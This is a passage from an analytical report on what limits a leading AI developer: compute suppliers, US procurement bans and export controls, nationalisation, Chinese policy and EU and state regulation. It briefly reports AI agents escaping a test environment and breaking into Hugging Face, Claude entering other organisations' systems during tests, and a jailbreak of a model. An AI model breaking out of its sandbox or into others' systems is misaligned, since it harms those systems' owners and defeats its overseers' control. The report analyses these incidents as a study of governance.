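A state order could give a supplier reason to stop supplying a leading developer, but such an order comes under the host state's powers. Without one, a supplier that refused to serve the developer would lose revenue from what might be its best customer.

Anthropic's contracts show how much revenue this can be. The company began with money from Amazon and Google, which agreed in 2023 to invest a combined $6 billion, and it spent much of that on their cloud services. Its prospectus put its commitments for compute and chips at $895.4 billion through 2045, most of which it cannot cancel, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic is racing to obtain the AI boom’s most vital resource*. These are the largest contracts with individual suppliers that the newspaper lists:

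| Supplier | Anthropic's commitment | Supplier's other ties to Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Google | $121.3 billion | Shareholder, reseller and rival |
| SpaceX | $120.5 billion | Rival |
| Amazon | $110 billion | Shareholder, reseller and rival |
| Fluidstack | $50 billion | None listed |
| Microsoft | $44.9 billion | Rival |
| Lambda | $41.3 billion | None listed |

OpenAI also relies on others for its compute, including Microsoft, which is one of its largest investors.

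Long contracts protect a developer's suppliers more clearly than they protect the developer. thezvi's *Anthropic Files Its S-1* quotes a Wall Street Journal report that Anthropic must pay Google, Amazon and Microsoft the agreed sums "regardless of actual usage". A supplier that refused to deliver would presumably lose those payments and might owe damages. But damages paid years later would not restore a training run, so a supplier with a strong enough motive could break the contract and deal with the legal dispute afterwards.

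SpaceX's dealings with Anthropic are the best available test of how suppliers behave. SpaceX owns xAI, which develops the Grok models. SpaceX's chief executive, Elon Musk, had publicly called Anthropic "evil" earlier in 2026, but in May he leased the company all of Colossus 1, a data centre in Memphis that xAI had built to train Grok. HotHardware's *Anthropic Inks Massive SpaceX Compute Deal Ahead of $2 Trillion IPO* put the capacity at more than 300 megawatts and 220,000 Nvidia GPUs, including an expansion into a second data centre.

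SpaceX probably rented the chips to Anthropic, a rival, for the money. Anthropic agreed to pay $1.25 billion a month, or $15 billion a year. SpaceX's whole AI division had revenue of $3.2 billion in 2025 and lost $6.4 billion, according to Barchart's *The 180-Day Lease Holding Up SpaceX's $2 Trillion IPO*. Grok had too few users to need all the chips, so SpaceX could rent out chips that would otherwise sit idle.

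Either SpaceX or Anthropic could cancel the Colossus lease on 90 days' notice after the first 180 days, Musk explains in The Telegraph India's *Elon Musk says SpaceX signed six-month Colossus AI lease agreement with Anthropic*. He adds that if compute became very scarce, "we might need it back at some point". The parties later enlarged the deal and moved back the earliest exit date. Cape Fear Advisors (2026) calculate in *Anthropic and SpaceX* that the payments will reach about $3.1 billion a month at full delivery. SpaceX can give notice on the first of two agreements from January 2027 and leave by early April. It can leave the second by the end of May.

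At that rate Anthropic would pay SpaceX about $37 billion a year, roughly twice SpaceX's total revenue in 2025. Losing SpaceX would be just as hard for Anthropic. *Anthropic, Amended* (2026), by the same analysts, puts expected payments to Anthropic's longer-term suppliers at about $46 billion in the year to September 2027. Spending is only a rough guide to capacity, since short-term compute costs more, but a single rival may soon supply a large part of Anthropic's compute under an agreement that can be ended on 90 days' notice. Much of the planned replacement capacity depends on other companies' financing, buildings or permits, and it might not be ready in time.

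### Suppliers that are investors, lenders and rivals

Suppliers that own part of a developer profit from its success. Amazon had invested $8 billion in Anthropic by April 2026, when it promised up to $25 billion more, according to the investment firm InterCapital. In return, Anthropic promised to spend more than $100 billion on Amazon's cloud over ten years. Fortune (2026) expected Amazon and Google to be among the biggest winners when Anthropic sold shares to the public. If Anthropic gained a large lead, both companies would profit as shareholders and as suppliers. They could also raise their prices when contracts came up for renewal, which would make the lead more expensive to maintain but would not end it.

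Google and Amazon's shares in Anthropic give them little direct control. The stock they receive has no vote except where the law requires one, and Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes the holders of this stock as mainly strategic business partners. To change the company's behaviour, Google and Amazon would have to use their position as suppliers.

Some suppliers also stand to lose money if their customer fails. In October 2026, banks and investors agreed to finance a new company that will buy $63 billion of Broadcom equipment and lease it to Anthropic. Broadcom, which turns Google's TPU designs into finished chips, has guaranteed part of the debt. If Anthropic stopped paying, Broadcom could owe up to about $43 billion, according to UA.News' *Anthropic discloses $895.4B in data center commitments*.

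Under a separate agreement, Broadcom may lend Anthropic up to $42 billion to cover lease payments. The interest rate rises from 9 to 13 per cent if Anthropic misses its revenue targets. These terms would raise borrowing costs for a developer in financial trouble, but a leader with fast-growing revenue would meet its targets and pay the lower rate.

Outside lenders seem unlikely to hold back a leader either. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) uses Anthropic's construction plans to argue that financing is unlikely to be the immediate limit on frontier compute. Anthropic had $146.6 billion in cash, short-term investments and available credit at the end of September 2026, but this was less than a sixth of its long-term commitments, so lenders could regain influence if its revenue fell short of expectations.

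Competition gives some suppliers a motive to act against a leader. Google, Amazon and Microsoft develop their own AI models, and NDTV Profit's *Anthropic S-1 Confronts Doomsday* reports Anthropic's warning that these companies could favour those models in pricing, placement or access to compute. They could do this without breaking a contract, for example by keeping their next batch of chips for themselves in a shortage.

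A decisive lead could strengthen this motive. As long as Google's models are about as good as Anthropic's, Google can sell its own models and also profit from Anthropic's growth. If Anthropic's systems threatened to take over Google's other businesses, Google's shares in Anthropic and its cloud revenue might no longer make up for the damage. But Google would have to recognise the threat in time to act, which would be difficult if Anthropic kept its best model to itself.

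If one supplier refused to serve the developer, others could win the developer's business. Suppliers could prevent this by refusing together, but agreeing not to serve a competitor could expose them to antitrust lawsuits. The most likely private restraint is therefore that a supplier gives its own models priority, though the Musk lease suggests that even a hostile supplier may not do this while it has spare chips.

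### How a leader could escape its suppliers

The quickest way to become less dependent on one cloud provider is to use several. If a developer splits its compute equally among five providers, losing one removes 20 per cent of it, though the developer cannot easily replace that share when every provider is short of chips. Morningstar's *Anthropic’s IPO will be huge—and risky* credits Anthropic's spread of suppliers with giving it more room for error than a smaller laboratory, but also distinguishes capacity under contract from capacity that has permits and power.

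Using several providers also doesn't reduce a developer's dependence on a supplier they all rely on. Anthropic can move work from Nvidia's chips to Google's or Amazon's, but its prospectus still lists TSMC as a major vulnerability.

A developer can go further by taking over parts of the data centre. Anthropic buys some chips directly from Nvidia, AMD and Broadcom, and it helps design buildings that other companies will construct and operate. CNA's *Anthropic secures $3.4 billion generator deal for AI data centers, FT reports* describes Anthropic's reported purchase of commitments for 1.7 gigawatts of gas-fired generators in September 2026, which Reuters could not confirm. By comparison, Anthropic expected to have more than 3.5 gigawatts of compute that year.

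Physical control matters more here than legal ownership. If another company ran the building, it could switch off chips that Anthropic owned. If Anthropic's own staff ran the building, the owner of leased chips would need a court order or somebody willing to enter the site to switch them off. Generators reduce a developer's dependence on the local grid but leave it reliant on others for gas, spare parts and new turbines. According to Pakistan Times' *Anthropic Reportedly Signs $3.4 Billion Deal to Secure Power*, turbine orders had passed 100 gigawatts, while factories could make only 60 to 70 gigawatts' worth a year.

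A leader that started building its own data centres only after its cloud provider had become hostile would probably be too late, because building takes time even for a company with plenty of money. xAI's Colossus 1 was built unusually fast and still took 122 days. Anthropic's April 2026 agreement with Google and Broadcom covered about 3.5 gigawatts of TPUs, but The Next Web's *Anthropic signs biggest compute deal yet with Google and Broadcom* (2026) gives 2027 as the earliest date they could come into use. In upstate New York, a contractor building a data centre for Anthropic had to compete with a football stadium for electricians.

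Better algorithms can let a developer do more with the chips it already has. If the compute needed for a given capability continued to halve every eight months, a leader would need only about 35 per cent as much after a year. In the example of the embargo, its 2 units could then do work that would have taken about 5.7 units at the start. But if its rival learned the same methods and improved equally, the rival would still draw level after twelve months. Automated AI research could speed up these improvements, which is another reason an embargo on new chips might act too slowly.

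### Renting compute compared with Google's position

Google has already taken most of these steps. It designs its own AI chips, runs them in its own data centres and can pay for more with money from its advertising and cloud businesses. No outside cloud provider can remove half of its compute in a day, so this fast-acting constraint would be absent from the start if Google became the leader.

Google owns no advanced chip factory, so it depends on TSMC and, through TSMC, on ASML. It also needs memory, and electricity at every site. Designing its own chips frees it from Nvidia's prices but makes it easier for a supplier to single out. TSMC could refuse to make TPUs without affecting Nvidia's orders, whereas a developer that uses Nvidia's chips is one of many buyers of the same product. But a refusal would only cut off new chips. Google would keep the chips it already has, and perhaps a year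 or more of advantage over a smaller rival.

Google also supplies cloud capacity and TPUs to Anthropic, one of its main competitors, and could slow Anthropic by withholding them if Anthropic took the lead. Anthropic would have no comparable way to slow Google if Google led, and would depend on Google for the chips it needed to catch up.

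## The powers of the host state

Most suppliers have little reason to stop serving a leading developer, but a government could order them to. A government can also act on the developer directly. The host state is the state whose territory, law and armed forces a developer operates under, which for OpenAI, Anthropic and Google is the United States. In 2026 the American government used two of its powers against Anthropic. It barred the company's models from military work and briefly barred foreigners from using the two most advanced ones.

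### Six powers over a single company

| Power | Main legal basis | Speed | Main limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exclusion from procurement | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 (FASCSA); a defence procurement law, 10 U.S.C. § 3252 | Days, though removing software takes months | Affects only government work |
| Export controls | Export Control Reform Act of 2018 | Hours | Cover only foreign users and staff |
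| Defense Production Act | The act itself, from 1950 | Days for an order, longer for the product | May not cover products that don't exist yet |
| Emergency economic powers | International Emergency Economic Powers Act of 1977 | Days | The threat must come largely from abroad |
| Criminal law | Federal criminal statutes | Days for a search or arrest, often years for a conviction | Prosecutors must prove an offence |
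| Nationalisation | Probably a new act of Congress | Months, unless Congress hurries | Compensation, and staff who can leave |

The speeds for procurement and export controls come from the Anthropic cases. The others are rough estimates.

The Defense Production Act, which dates from the Korean War, lets the president make companies accept government orders and fill them before any others. *Can You Nationalize a Frontier AI Lab?*, by the blogger jhallard, traces the act's use from steel and ships to medical supplies during the Covid-19 pandemic. In February 2026 the Department of Defense threatened to use it to make Anthropic change its terms of service.

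An order for an existing model would resemble an order for steel. An order to retrain the model so that it stopped refusing certain tasks would be harder to enforce, because officials could not specify exactly what the training should produce. jhallard notes that it is unclear whether the government can make a company produce something new, even simple goods such as face masks. The act also lets the government demand information. President Biden used that power in 2023 to order developers to report their largest training runs, and President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

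Under the emergency powers act, a president can declare a national emergency and then block transactions in which foreigners have an interest. This could cut a developer off from foreign investors and customers. But the emergency must involve a threat that comes wholly or largely from outside the country, and an American company's lead hardly meets that condition, even if it worries the company's own government.

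Criminal law mostly backs up the other powers, because a capability lead is not itself a crime but disobeying a lawful export order can be. Executives who might risk their company's money are likely to be more careful when they could go to prison.

### Anthropic's exclusion from military work

Anthropic had a $200 million contract with the Pentagon and was the first frontier developer to put its models on classified government networks, according to a legal analysis in the National Law Review. The Pentagon began using Claude in March 2025 under a special usage policy for government, and that September it demanded that Anthropic allow "all lawful uses". The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label* reports that Anthropic later told a court it had agreed to drop every restriction except its bans on mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare.

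The Pentagon argues that the armed forces can't depend on software whose maker decides how they may use it. Emil Michael, the under secretary of war for research and engineering, said on CNBC that the department's suppliers are largely weapons developers, so a model they can't use for weapons is a risk to the whole supply chain. Freedom Bunker's *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) quotes him as saying that Anthropic's terms ruled out weapons development and battlefield management. Those restrictions are much broader than the two Anthropic says it kept, so the two sides also disagree about what the contract would have forbidden.

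Anthropic argues that a company can refuse to sell certain uses of its product without becoming a threat to national security, and that the government could simply have ended the contract. OpenAI says its own Pentagon contracts rule out mass domestic surveillance and directing autonomous weapons, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Pentagon Hand Caroline Zier Now Leads OpenAI's Limits on Military Artificial Intelligence* (2026), so limits on these subjects evidently did not disqualify every supplier. The difference may lie in who decides whether a use is acceptable, since OpenAI says companies should help inform such decisions rather than make them alone.

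On 27 February 2026 Trump and the secretary of war, Pete Hegseth, announced on social media that they intended to remove Anthropic from the federal supply chain. On 3 March Hegseth formally determined that Claude was a significant supply chain risk, that the matter was urgent and that no milder measure was reasonably available. The Department of War issued one designation under FASCSA and another under section 3252. It gave its own offices 180 days to remove all Anthropic products and barred contractors from using them in work for the department. According to *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026), no American company had received this label before.

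Anthropic challenged the two designations in different courts. In California, Judge Rita Lin struck down the section 3252 designation on 27 August. That law concerns the risk that an "adversary" will sabotage or subvert a system, and she found that it did not cover a company enforcing its contract terms in good faith. She also found that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing Anthropic for its public statements about AI.

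On 25 September the D.C. Circuit upheld the FASCSA designation by two votes to one. FASCSA covers the risk that someone will sabotage a product, maliciously add an unwanted function, extract data "or otherwise manipulate" it. Anthropic argued that "manipulate" must share the hostile meaning of the words around it. Judge Katsas, writing for the majority, disagreed and held that Anthropic manipulated Claude when it trained the model to refuse certain tasks, whatever its reasons. He distinguished the California case because the wording of section 3252, the statute at issue there, more clearly implies hostile intent.

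The majority also accepted that Hegseth could cut off Claude entirely instead of reviewing its uses system by system. It doubted that the label had done Anthropic special harm, since the company's reported valuation had risen above $900 billion in the meantime. The judges excused the lack of a full hearing beforehand because the government had to act quickly. *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, 2026) notes that the Iran war began within days of the dispute. On free speech, the majority found that the failed contract talks had caused the exclusion, since the Pentagon had kept doing business with Anthropic through years of public advocacy.

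Judge Henderson dissented, arguing that the phrase "or otherwise manipulate" covers only subversive or deceptive acts, like the words before it. She warned that the majority's reading would let the government blacklist any contractor that enforced a lawful restriction officials disliked. According to the National Law Review's analysis, for example, a software company that can cut off customers for not paying their bills might also count as a supply chain risk.

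On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case. Supporters of the request included Leon Panetta, a former CIA director, as Foretek (2026) reports in *Catholic Scholars, Ex-Nat'l Security Officials Back Anthropic*. The government opposed the request on 18 November. Two days later, Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, predicted that the court would probably rehear the case, because it had reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018.

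Reports differ about whether the ban survived because the courts ruled in opposite ways. According to a later article in the National Law Review, the California court permanently blocked the section 3252 designation, but the FASCSA designation remains in force. The Pentagon can therefore still exclude Anthropic and stop contractors from using Claude to perform covered contracts. The FASCSA designation doesn't forbid contractors to use Claude in unrelated commercial work, but the boundary is unclear for shared tools such as personnel software, and some contractors may drop Claude altogether to be safe.

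The exclusion has not stopped Anthropic from growing. The company claims to have lost billions of dollars in business, but it still raised $81.3 billion when it sold shares to the public in November, according to Adevărul's *Conflictul dintre Pentagon și compania care dezvoltă Claude*. A government that refuses to buy from a company has about as much influence over it as any other large customer, plus its influence over what its contractors buy. A leading developer with plenty of other buyers could do without business from the government and its contractors.

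The Pentagon also found it hard to stop using Claude. Freedom Bunker, citing CNBC, reports that the Pentagon relied on Anthropic's models in the Iran war even after the talks had failed. In mid-June, more than three months after the designation, the department said it had moved at least two thirds of its AI work off Anthropic's models, according to Fortune (2026).

### The withdrawal of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

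The export control case began with Mythos, a model that Anthropic considered too dangerous for general release. Mythos could find unknown software flaws and combine them into working attacks. In April 2026 Anthropic gave it to 12 American technology and financial companies so that they could repair their systems before hackers attacked. The company added about 40 more companies in consultation with security agencies, and the government later approved a list of 111 organisations, many of them abroad.

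Trust then broke down. Herrera and Nolan relay a Washington Post report that Anthropic added about 50 more organisations to the list and informed officials only afterwards. One was a South Korean telecommunications company that the administration suspected of ties to China. A source close to Anthropic said it quickly cut off a telecommunications company when the government asked. The National Security Agency was already pressing for emergency export controls before the next model came out.

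On 9 June Anthropic launched Fable 5, which had the abilities of Mythos 5 plus safeguards meant to make it suitable for the general public. Mythos 5 went only to selected users. A source close to the company told Axios that Anthropic had informed the government about the launch several times and nobody had objected. Axios's *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) reconstructs the next few days.

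Researchers at Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors and cloud suppliers, found a jailbreak, a way to get past the model's safeguards. On Thursday 11 June Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned it to White House officials during a call about another matter. They encouraged him to tell the treasury secretary, Scott Bessent. He did so the same day, adding that other companies' models worried him too. At least five other companies called officials that evening and the next morning, according to Axios. It is unclear whether Jassy expected the government to respond with export controls.

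On Friday officials spent hours trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model. According to a source at the company, they called at 1 p.m. and gave it 90 minutes to take down both models because of a threat they did not describe. A letter from the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, arrived at 5.21 p.m. Both models were offline by about 10 p.m., roughly a day after Jassy's warning.

The letter required a licence before any foreign national could use either model, anywhere in the world. This included foreigners inside the United States, because American law treats giving them controlled technology as a "deemed export". Anthropic's own foreign employees therefore lost access. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), the company announced that it was disabling both models for everyone to be sure of complying. It later explained in *Redeploying Fable 5*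 (2026) that it had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time. Its other models remained available.

Anthropic objected that the jailbreak was narrow and had exposed only a few minor flaws that were already known. It said that other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could find the same flaws without a jailbreak. No developer could yet make a model completely resistant to jailbreaks, so applying the same standard across the industry would halt new releases. Katie Moussouris, a security executive who read Amazon's report, also thought the government had overreacted. She said the researchers had asked the kind of questions that people defending a system would ask.

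Officials replied that no other company's model was as dangerous as Mythos. A source familiar with the government's thinking told Axios that the government would not have issued the order if Anthropic had taken the warning seriously and fixed the model or paused access. The security researcher Peter Girnus was also unsympathetic, writing in a post that a company that keeps calling its product a munition should expect a government to believe it sooner or later (quoted in Kahn, 2026, *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models*).

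Senior technical staff from Anthropic flew to Washington that weekend, but the talks had stalled by Tuesday. On 26 June Lutnick sent a second letter, which let certain trusted partners and Anthropic's foreign staff use Mythos 5 again. He lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Anthropic restored access the next day.

| Date in 2026 | Fable 5 | Mythos 5 |
|---|---|---|
| 9 June | On general release | Selected users only |
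| 12 June | Offline for everyone | Offline for everyone |
| 26 June | Still offline | Approved American organisations |
| 1 July | On general release again | Free of export controls, but still for selected users |

Anthropic announced on 30 June that the government had lifted its controls on both Fable 5 and Mythos 5, although a column in Business Standard states that it lifted them only on Fable 5. Mythos 5 was still hard to obtain on 1 July because Anthropic had never offered it to the public. Constellation Research's *Anthropic starts to restore Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* reports that the company was still working with the government to widen access.

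The government gained lasting influence from the settlement. Anthropic promised to report security risks and malicious use, and to agree with officials on release procedures for current and future models. The Commerce Department reserved the right to require licences again if the company broke these promises or circumstances changed, according to Cyber Security News (2026). Bove (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* that Anthropic also agreed to let federal authorities test its frontier models before release.

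### Whether the June order was lawful

Lutnick used an "is informed" letter, a private notice telling a company that it needs a licence for particular exports. Commerce has often sent such letters to stop chip companies supplying specific Chinese customers. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* found no precedent for one that covered every foreigner in the world.

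Lutnick cited two legal grounds, which Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) examines. One is a power to impose temporary controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The other is a rule about exports that might reach the military intelligence services of countries such as China and Russia. Mythos 5's hacking abilities give the government some factual basis for fearing that it could reach them, but the rule had never supported a worldwide ban.

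It is also doubtful whether using a model over the internet counts as an export. The customer sends a question and receives an answer, while the model's weights stay on the developer's servers. In 2009, 2011 and 2014, the Commerce Department advised companies that remote access to software was not an export if no technology or source code was transferred. Congress was considering a bill to give the department power over remote access, which suggests that some legislators thought it lacked that power.

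Anthropic complied anyway. One of its customers, a company with employees in Canada, sued to overturn the order, but Commerce lifted the controls within three weeks. The government therefore got the shutdown and a list of promises without having to win the legal argument.

### What these orders could do to a leader

The June case meets the five conditions for a binding constraint unusually well. Officials could see the danger because Amazon had warned them, could act by threatening penalties, and had a reason to do so. Anthropic could not switch to another government, and one day was far too short for it to become independent.

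If Anthropic had kept both models inside the company, Amazon would have had nothing to test and Jassy nothing to report. Even if officials had found out some other way, export controls would have barred only Anthropic's foreign staff from using the models. American employees could have kept using them for research, because nothing would have been exported. A leader that planned for this could put only citizens on its most sensitive projects, though it would lose many good researchers. To stop such a project, the government would need another power, such as an emergency law or seizure, and could expect a harder fight in court.

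Moving abroad would be less promising. The company would have to take its weights with it, and an export order could forbid that. It would also need foreign data centres big enough to replace its American ones. Equipment would be harder to move than staff, so a government that acted early could keep most of what it wanted to control.

Different parts of the government also wanted different things. The Commerce Department cut off everyone's access to Mythos 5, then restored it first to federal agencies and infrastructure companies. The Pentagon had called Anthropic a risk because the company would not let it use Claude more freely. A government that needs a leading developer's technology will be slower to shut it down, and this matters more as the lead grows.

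Officials could also repeat the June order. In October 2026 Michael, who had joined Trump's new "super intelligence" task force, said he would use export controls and other executive powers against AI companies that did not cooperate (The Information, *Pentagon’s Emil Michael Vows Export Controls if AI Labs Don’t Cooperate*). Companies had reason to believe him, since in June OpenAI had limited the release of GPT-5.6 to vetted partners at the government's request, without any public order.

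The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, replied that officials had too much discretion. No published standard defines cooperation or says when a model is too dangerous to sell. Any president could therefore threaten to withdraw a company's product because its answers seemed "too woke", while claiming to protect national security. Cato adds that a company can't challenge reasons it has never seen. This is slightly overstated, because courts can still decide whether an order exceeds the law or the Constitution. But Congress has exempted export controls from the ordinary procedure for judicial review of agency decisions, which makes a challenge harder.

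The courts were also much slower than the officials. Lin ruled 177 days after Hegseth's determination and the D.C. Circuit ruled after 206 days, when the 180-day removal period was over or nearly over. Commerce imposed and lifted its export controls in 18 days. A company that is losing customers may accept a quick settlement on bad terms even if it has a good chance of winning in court the next year.

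The government needs some discretion to act within hours. If Commerce had needed a judge's approval or a public consultation, Fable 5 would have stayed on sale for weeks. Anthropic accepts that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but wants a transparent process set by statute. Mayer Brown suggests a compromise for export controls, in which Commerce would publish the technical thresholds for models that worry it. Officials could still act quickly against a model that crossed a threshold, and companies would know the standard beforehand.

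### What nationalisation would give the state

A state that could not get what it wanted by giving orders might take over the company. American presidents can't safely do this on their own authority. In April 1952 President Truman seized most of the country's steel mills to prevent a strike during the Korean War, and in June the Supreme Court ruled that he needed authority from Congress. The Constitution also requires the government to pay for property it takes, and press estimates of Anthropic's value at its flotation ranged from about $1.5 trillion to almost $2 trillion.

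In principle, the state would acquire the model weights, the code, the research records and any chips and buildings the company owned. If the developer rented most of its compute, the state would acquire mainly contracts for it, and would have to take over the payments or requisition capacity from the cloud providers. jhallard estimates that officials could reassign existing data centres within weeks if the new users knew how to run them, but that redirecting orders for new chips could take months or years.

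If other companies continued to improve their models, the seized weights would quickly lose value, and jhallard thinks the model would no longer lead the field within a quarter. Staying ahead depends on a small number of researchers, and much of what they know about why training runs succeed or fail has never been written down. They can also leave easily, because California doesn't enforce noncompete agreements and many of the best researchers are already too rich to need the job. Meta hired leading researchers from Google DeepMind and OpenAI for tens of millions of dollars each, yet jhallard judges that it did not regain a place among the top laboratories.

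jhallard, who has worked at a frontier laboratory, imagines how the damage would spread after the government forced Anthropic to strip the refusals out of a model. Staff stop working late and start documenting everything to protect themselves, so the job takes twice as long as usual. A few senior safety researchers resign, and managers spend months rearranging teams. Investors become nervous, which makes the company's huge compute commitments harder to finance. The government then guarantees its debts and asks for board seats and classified work in return, and security clearances divide the staff into groups that can't talk freely to each other. By the end it controls a company that is no longer at the frontier.

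The scenario is invented, but a simple calculation shows how much a slower pace would matter. If the leader is L months ahead and a takeover cuts its research speed by a fraction f, while its nearest rival carries on as before, the rival catches up after L/f months. A three-month lead would therefore last six months if the takeover halved the leader's research speed, and fifteen months if it cut that speed by only a fifth.

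This objection is weaker for a company with a decisive lead than for Anthropic in 2026. jhallard assumes that unhappy researchers can join a rival of about the same quality. If every rival were far behind, researchers who left would have to give up the best tools. And if AI systems did most of the research, the state would obtain most of the research capacity along with the weights and chips. It would still need some people who understood the systems, and would have to trust that the company had not trained the systems to resist the state.

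A state that nationalises the leading developer to use its systems against a foreign rival has to keep the laboratory working well. If the state only wants to stop the company from becoming too powerful, staff departures and delays largely serve that aim, provided the departing staff don't rebuild the project elsewhere. Nationalisation is therefore a more credible threat against a dangerous developer than against one the government badly needs.

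### China's controls on its own developers

The Chinese government also increased its control over AI developers in 2026, though the public evidence is thinner. Business Standard relays reports that China's commerce ministry met large technology companies to consider restricting, and perhaps banning, exports of their best models. Officials also wanted to limit who could invest in AI start-ups. They ordered Moonshot to obtain approval before accepting foreign venture capital, and Meta's $2 billion bid for the Chinese start-up Manus fell through.

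The United States used its export controls after Fable 5 was already on sale. Chinese legal scholars had discussed a law that would let the government confine frontier models to the domestic market or keep them from the public entirely. If the proposals became law, Chinese officials could restrict a model before its release. They already influence who may own the company. A Chinese developer with a large lead would therefore face its government's objections earlier than an American one, and would probably find fewer courts willing to hear its complaints.

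These controls had not ended open-weight releases by November, when Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro. Once foreigners have downloaded a model, neither the developer nor its government can take it back. To keep a decisive lead at home, China would have to stop open-weight releases before the leading model came out, and its developers would lose one of their main ways of winning users abroad.

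## Regulators, courts and foreign markets

The American government took Fable 5 offline within a day by writing to one company. Most law works more slowly, through rules that apply to every company in the same position. A legislature sets a duty, and a regulator collects information about whether companies are complying. If the regulator finds that one is not, it imposes a sanction meant to make the company change its conduct.

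A fast-moving leader could outpace each of these steps. Legislators write duties for existing technology, so the leader's newest methods may fall outside them. The company learns what its models can do months before a regulator thinks to ask. If a finding takes a year and the company replaces its best model every four months, the finding will concern a model three generations old. An appeal can take years more, and by then the company may have grown so much that the fine has little effect on it.

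Rules can also work before a regulator has finished enforcing them, because a company that expects to be caught may comply at once. Some duties, such as testing for dangerous abilities, apply to each new model, so a company cannot escape them by replacing the old one.

### The first months of enforcement in Europe

The European Union's AI Act is the main general law on frontier models. Developers of the most capable models must assess and reduce serious risks, have outside experts test them, monitor the models once they are on sale and report serious incidents. The European Commission, the EU's executive, supervises developers through its AI Office and gained its enforcement powers on 2 August 2026, as Stan reported in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (2026).

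The European Commission can demand documents from a developer and evaluate its model itself. Under *Article 93* of the EU AI Act, it may then ask the developer to comply with its duties, reduce a risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall the model. It can ask the developer to reduce a risk only if an evaluation has raised serious and substantiated concern about a risk to the whole Union. These measures are worded as requests, but under *Article 101* the Commission can fine a developer that refuses one up to 3 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

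The AI Office's first major case began before the Office had these powers. In July 2026, OpenAI was testing the hacking skills of AI agents, systems that carry out long tasks without a person approving each step. The agents escaped from their test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Anthropic then reviewed more than 140,000 of its test runs and found three incidents in which Claude had entered other organisations' systems, according to Hardwareluxx's *Hugging-Face-Hack*.

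| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 9 July | The OpenAI test that led to the attack begins |
| 2 August | The Commission's enforcement powers begin |
| 24 August | The AI Office sends developers its first formal requests for information |
| 11 September | A Commission spokesman mentions recalling models in extreme cases |
| October | The AI Office asks OpenAI and Anthropic about the incidents |
| 6 November | It sends both companies further questions |
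| December | The Commission plans formal proceedings, but may wait until January |

The August requests, which Mätzler describes in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, came only three weeks after the powers took effect. The spokesman's warning in September was unusually blunt. Cornelißen (2026), in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*, notes that the Commission had never before publicly linked a recall to specific incidents.

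By December, however, the Commission was still collecting information. Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* cited unnamed sources for the plan to open formal proceedings, while a spokesperson confirmed only that officials were assessing the companies' replies. Before imposing a fine, the Commission would have to establish a breach and hear the company's defence. The company could then challenge the fine at the EU's Court of Justice, which can review all the Commission's decisions under the act, according to Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 169*.

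Some of this delay arose because the law is new, and later cases may go faster. But the leader in the earlier example of a research burst had its full advantage for only about three months. That period would have ended before the Commission opened formal proceedings.

### What a fine costs and what a closed market costs

The maximum fine is 3 per cent of turnover, or $1.95 billion for a company with a turnover of $65 billion. That equals about 19 days of Anthropic's payments to SpaceX at full delivery, or about 4 per cent of a year's expected payments to Anthropic's longer-term suppliers.

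The Commission calculates the maximum from the previous year's turnover, which favours a company that is growing fast. If turnover had risen from $20 billion to $65 billion in a year, the maximum would be $600 million, less than 1 per cent of current turnover. A developer that did not release its models and sold almost nothing would face the €15 million maximum, which applies to any company with a turnover below €500 million.

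Losing the European market could cost much more than the maximum fine. Suppose the company with $65 billion in turnover earns a fifth of it in the EU. A sales ban would cost it $13 billion in revenue a year, almost seven times the fine. If half of that revenue goes to serving those customers, the lost profit is $6.5 billion a year, still more than three times the fine.

A company that left a foreign market would lose less if it were short of chips, because it could use the freed chips for other customers or for research. A leader in the middle of a research burst would probably have no chips to spare, so a closed market would hurt it less than a company with spare capacity.

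A leading developer would prefer to leave the EU if complying with the law cost it more than its European business was worth. Testing and paperwork are unlikely to cost $6.5 billion a year. A duty to delay its best model, or to let outsiders examine it, might cost more than that if the company expected the model to give it a decisive lead. It could also keep selling older models in Europe and withhold only the newest one.

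European customers would suffer from a withdrawal too. They could switch if rival models were about as good, and the Commission could then refuse to concede. But if one company were far ahead, its European customers would have to compete against foreign companies with much better tools, so they would press the Commission to concede. The American government might join them, since Trump has accused the EU of using its technology laws to target American companies.

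### State laws in America

Since 1 January 2026, California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act has required large frontier developers, those with yearly revenue above $500 million, to publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks and to follow it. They must report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, or within 24 hours if people are in imminent danger of death or serious injury. The state's attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation, which is about eight minutes of revenue for a company with yearly revenue of $65 billion.

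New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, requires developers to publish safety plans and report incidents within 72 hours. A first violation can cost up to $1 million and later ones up to $3 million. Illinois has gone further by requiring safety audits, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026).

California passed two more laws in autumn 2026. SB 813 creates a framework for independent organisations that assess AI models for safety, and AB 1405 creates a state registry of AI auditors and sets standards for their independence. Neither law lets the state shut down a dangerous model. In November, Governor Gavin Newsom proposed giving the state that power and limiting AI systems that design their own successors, as Random Lengths News reported in *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026).

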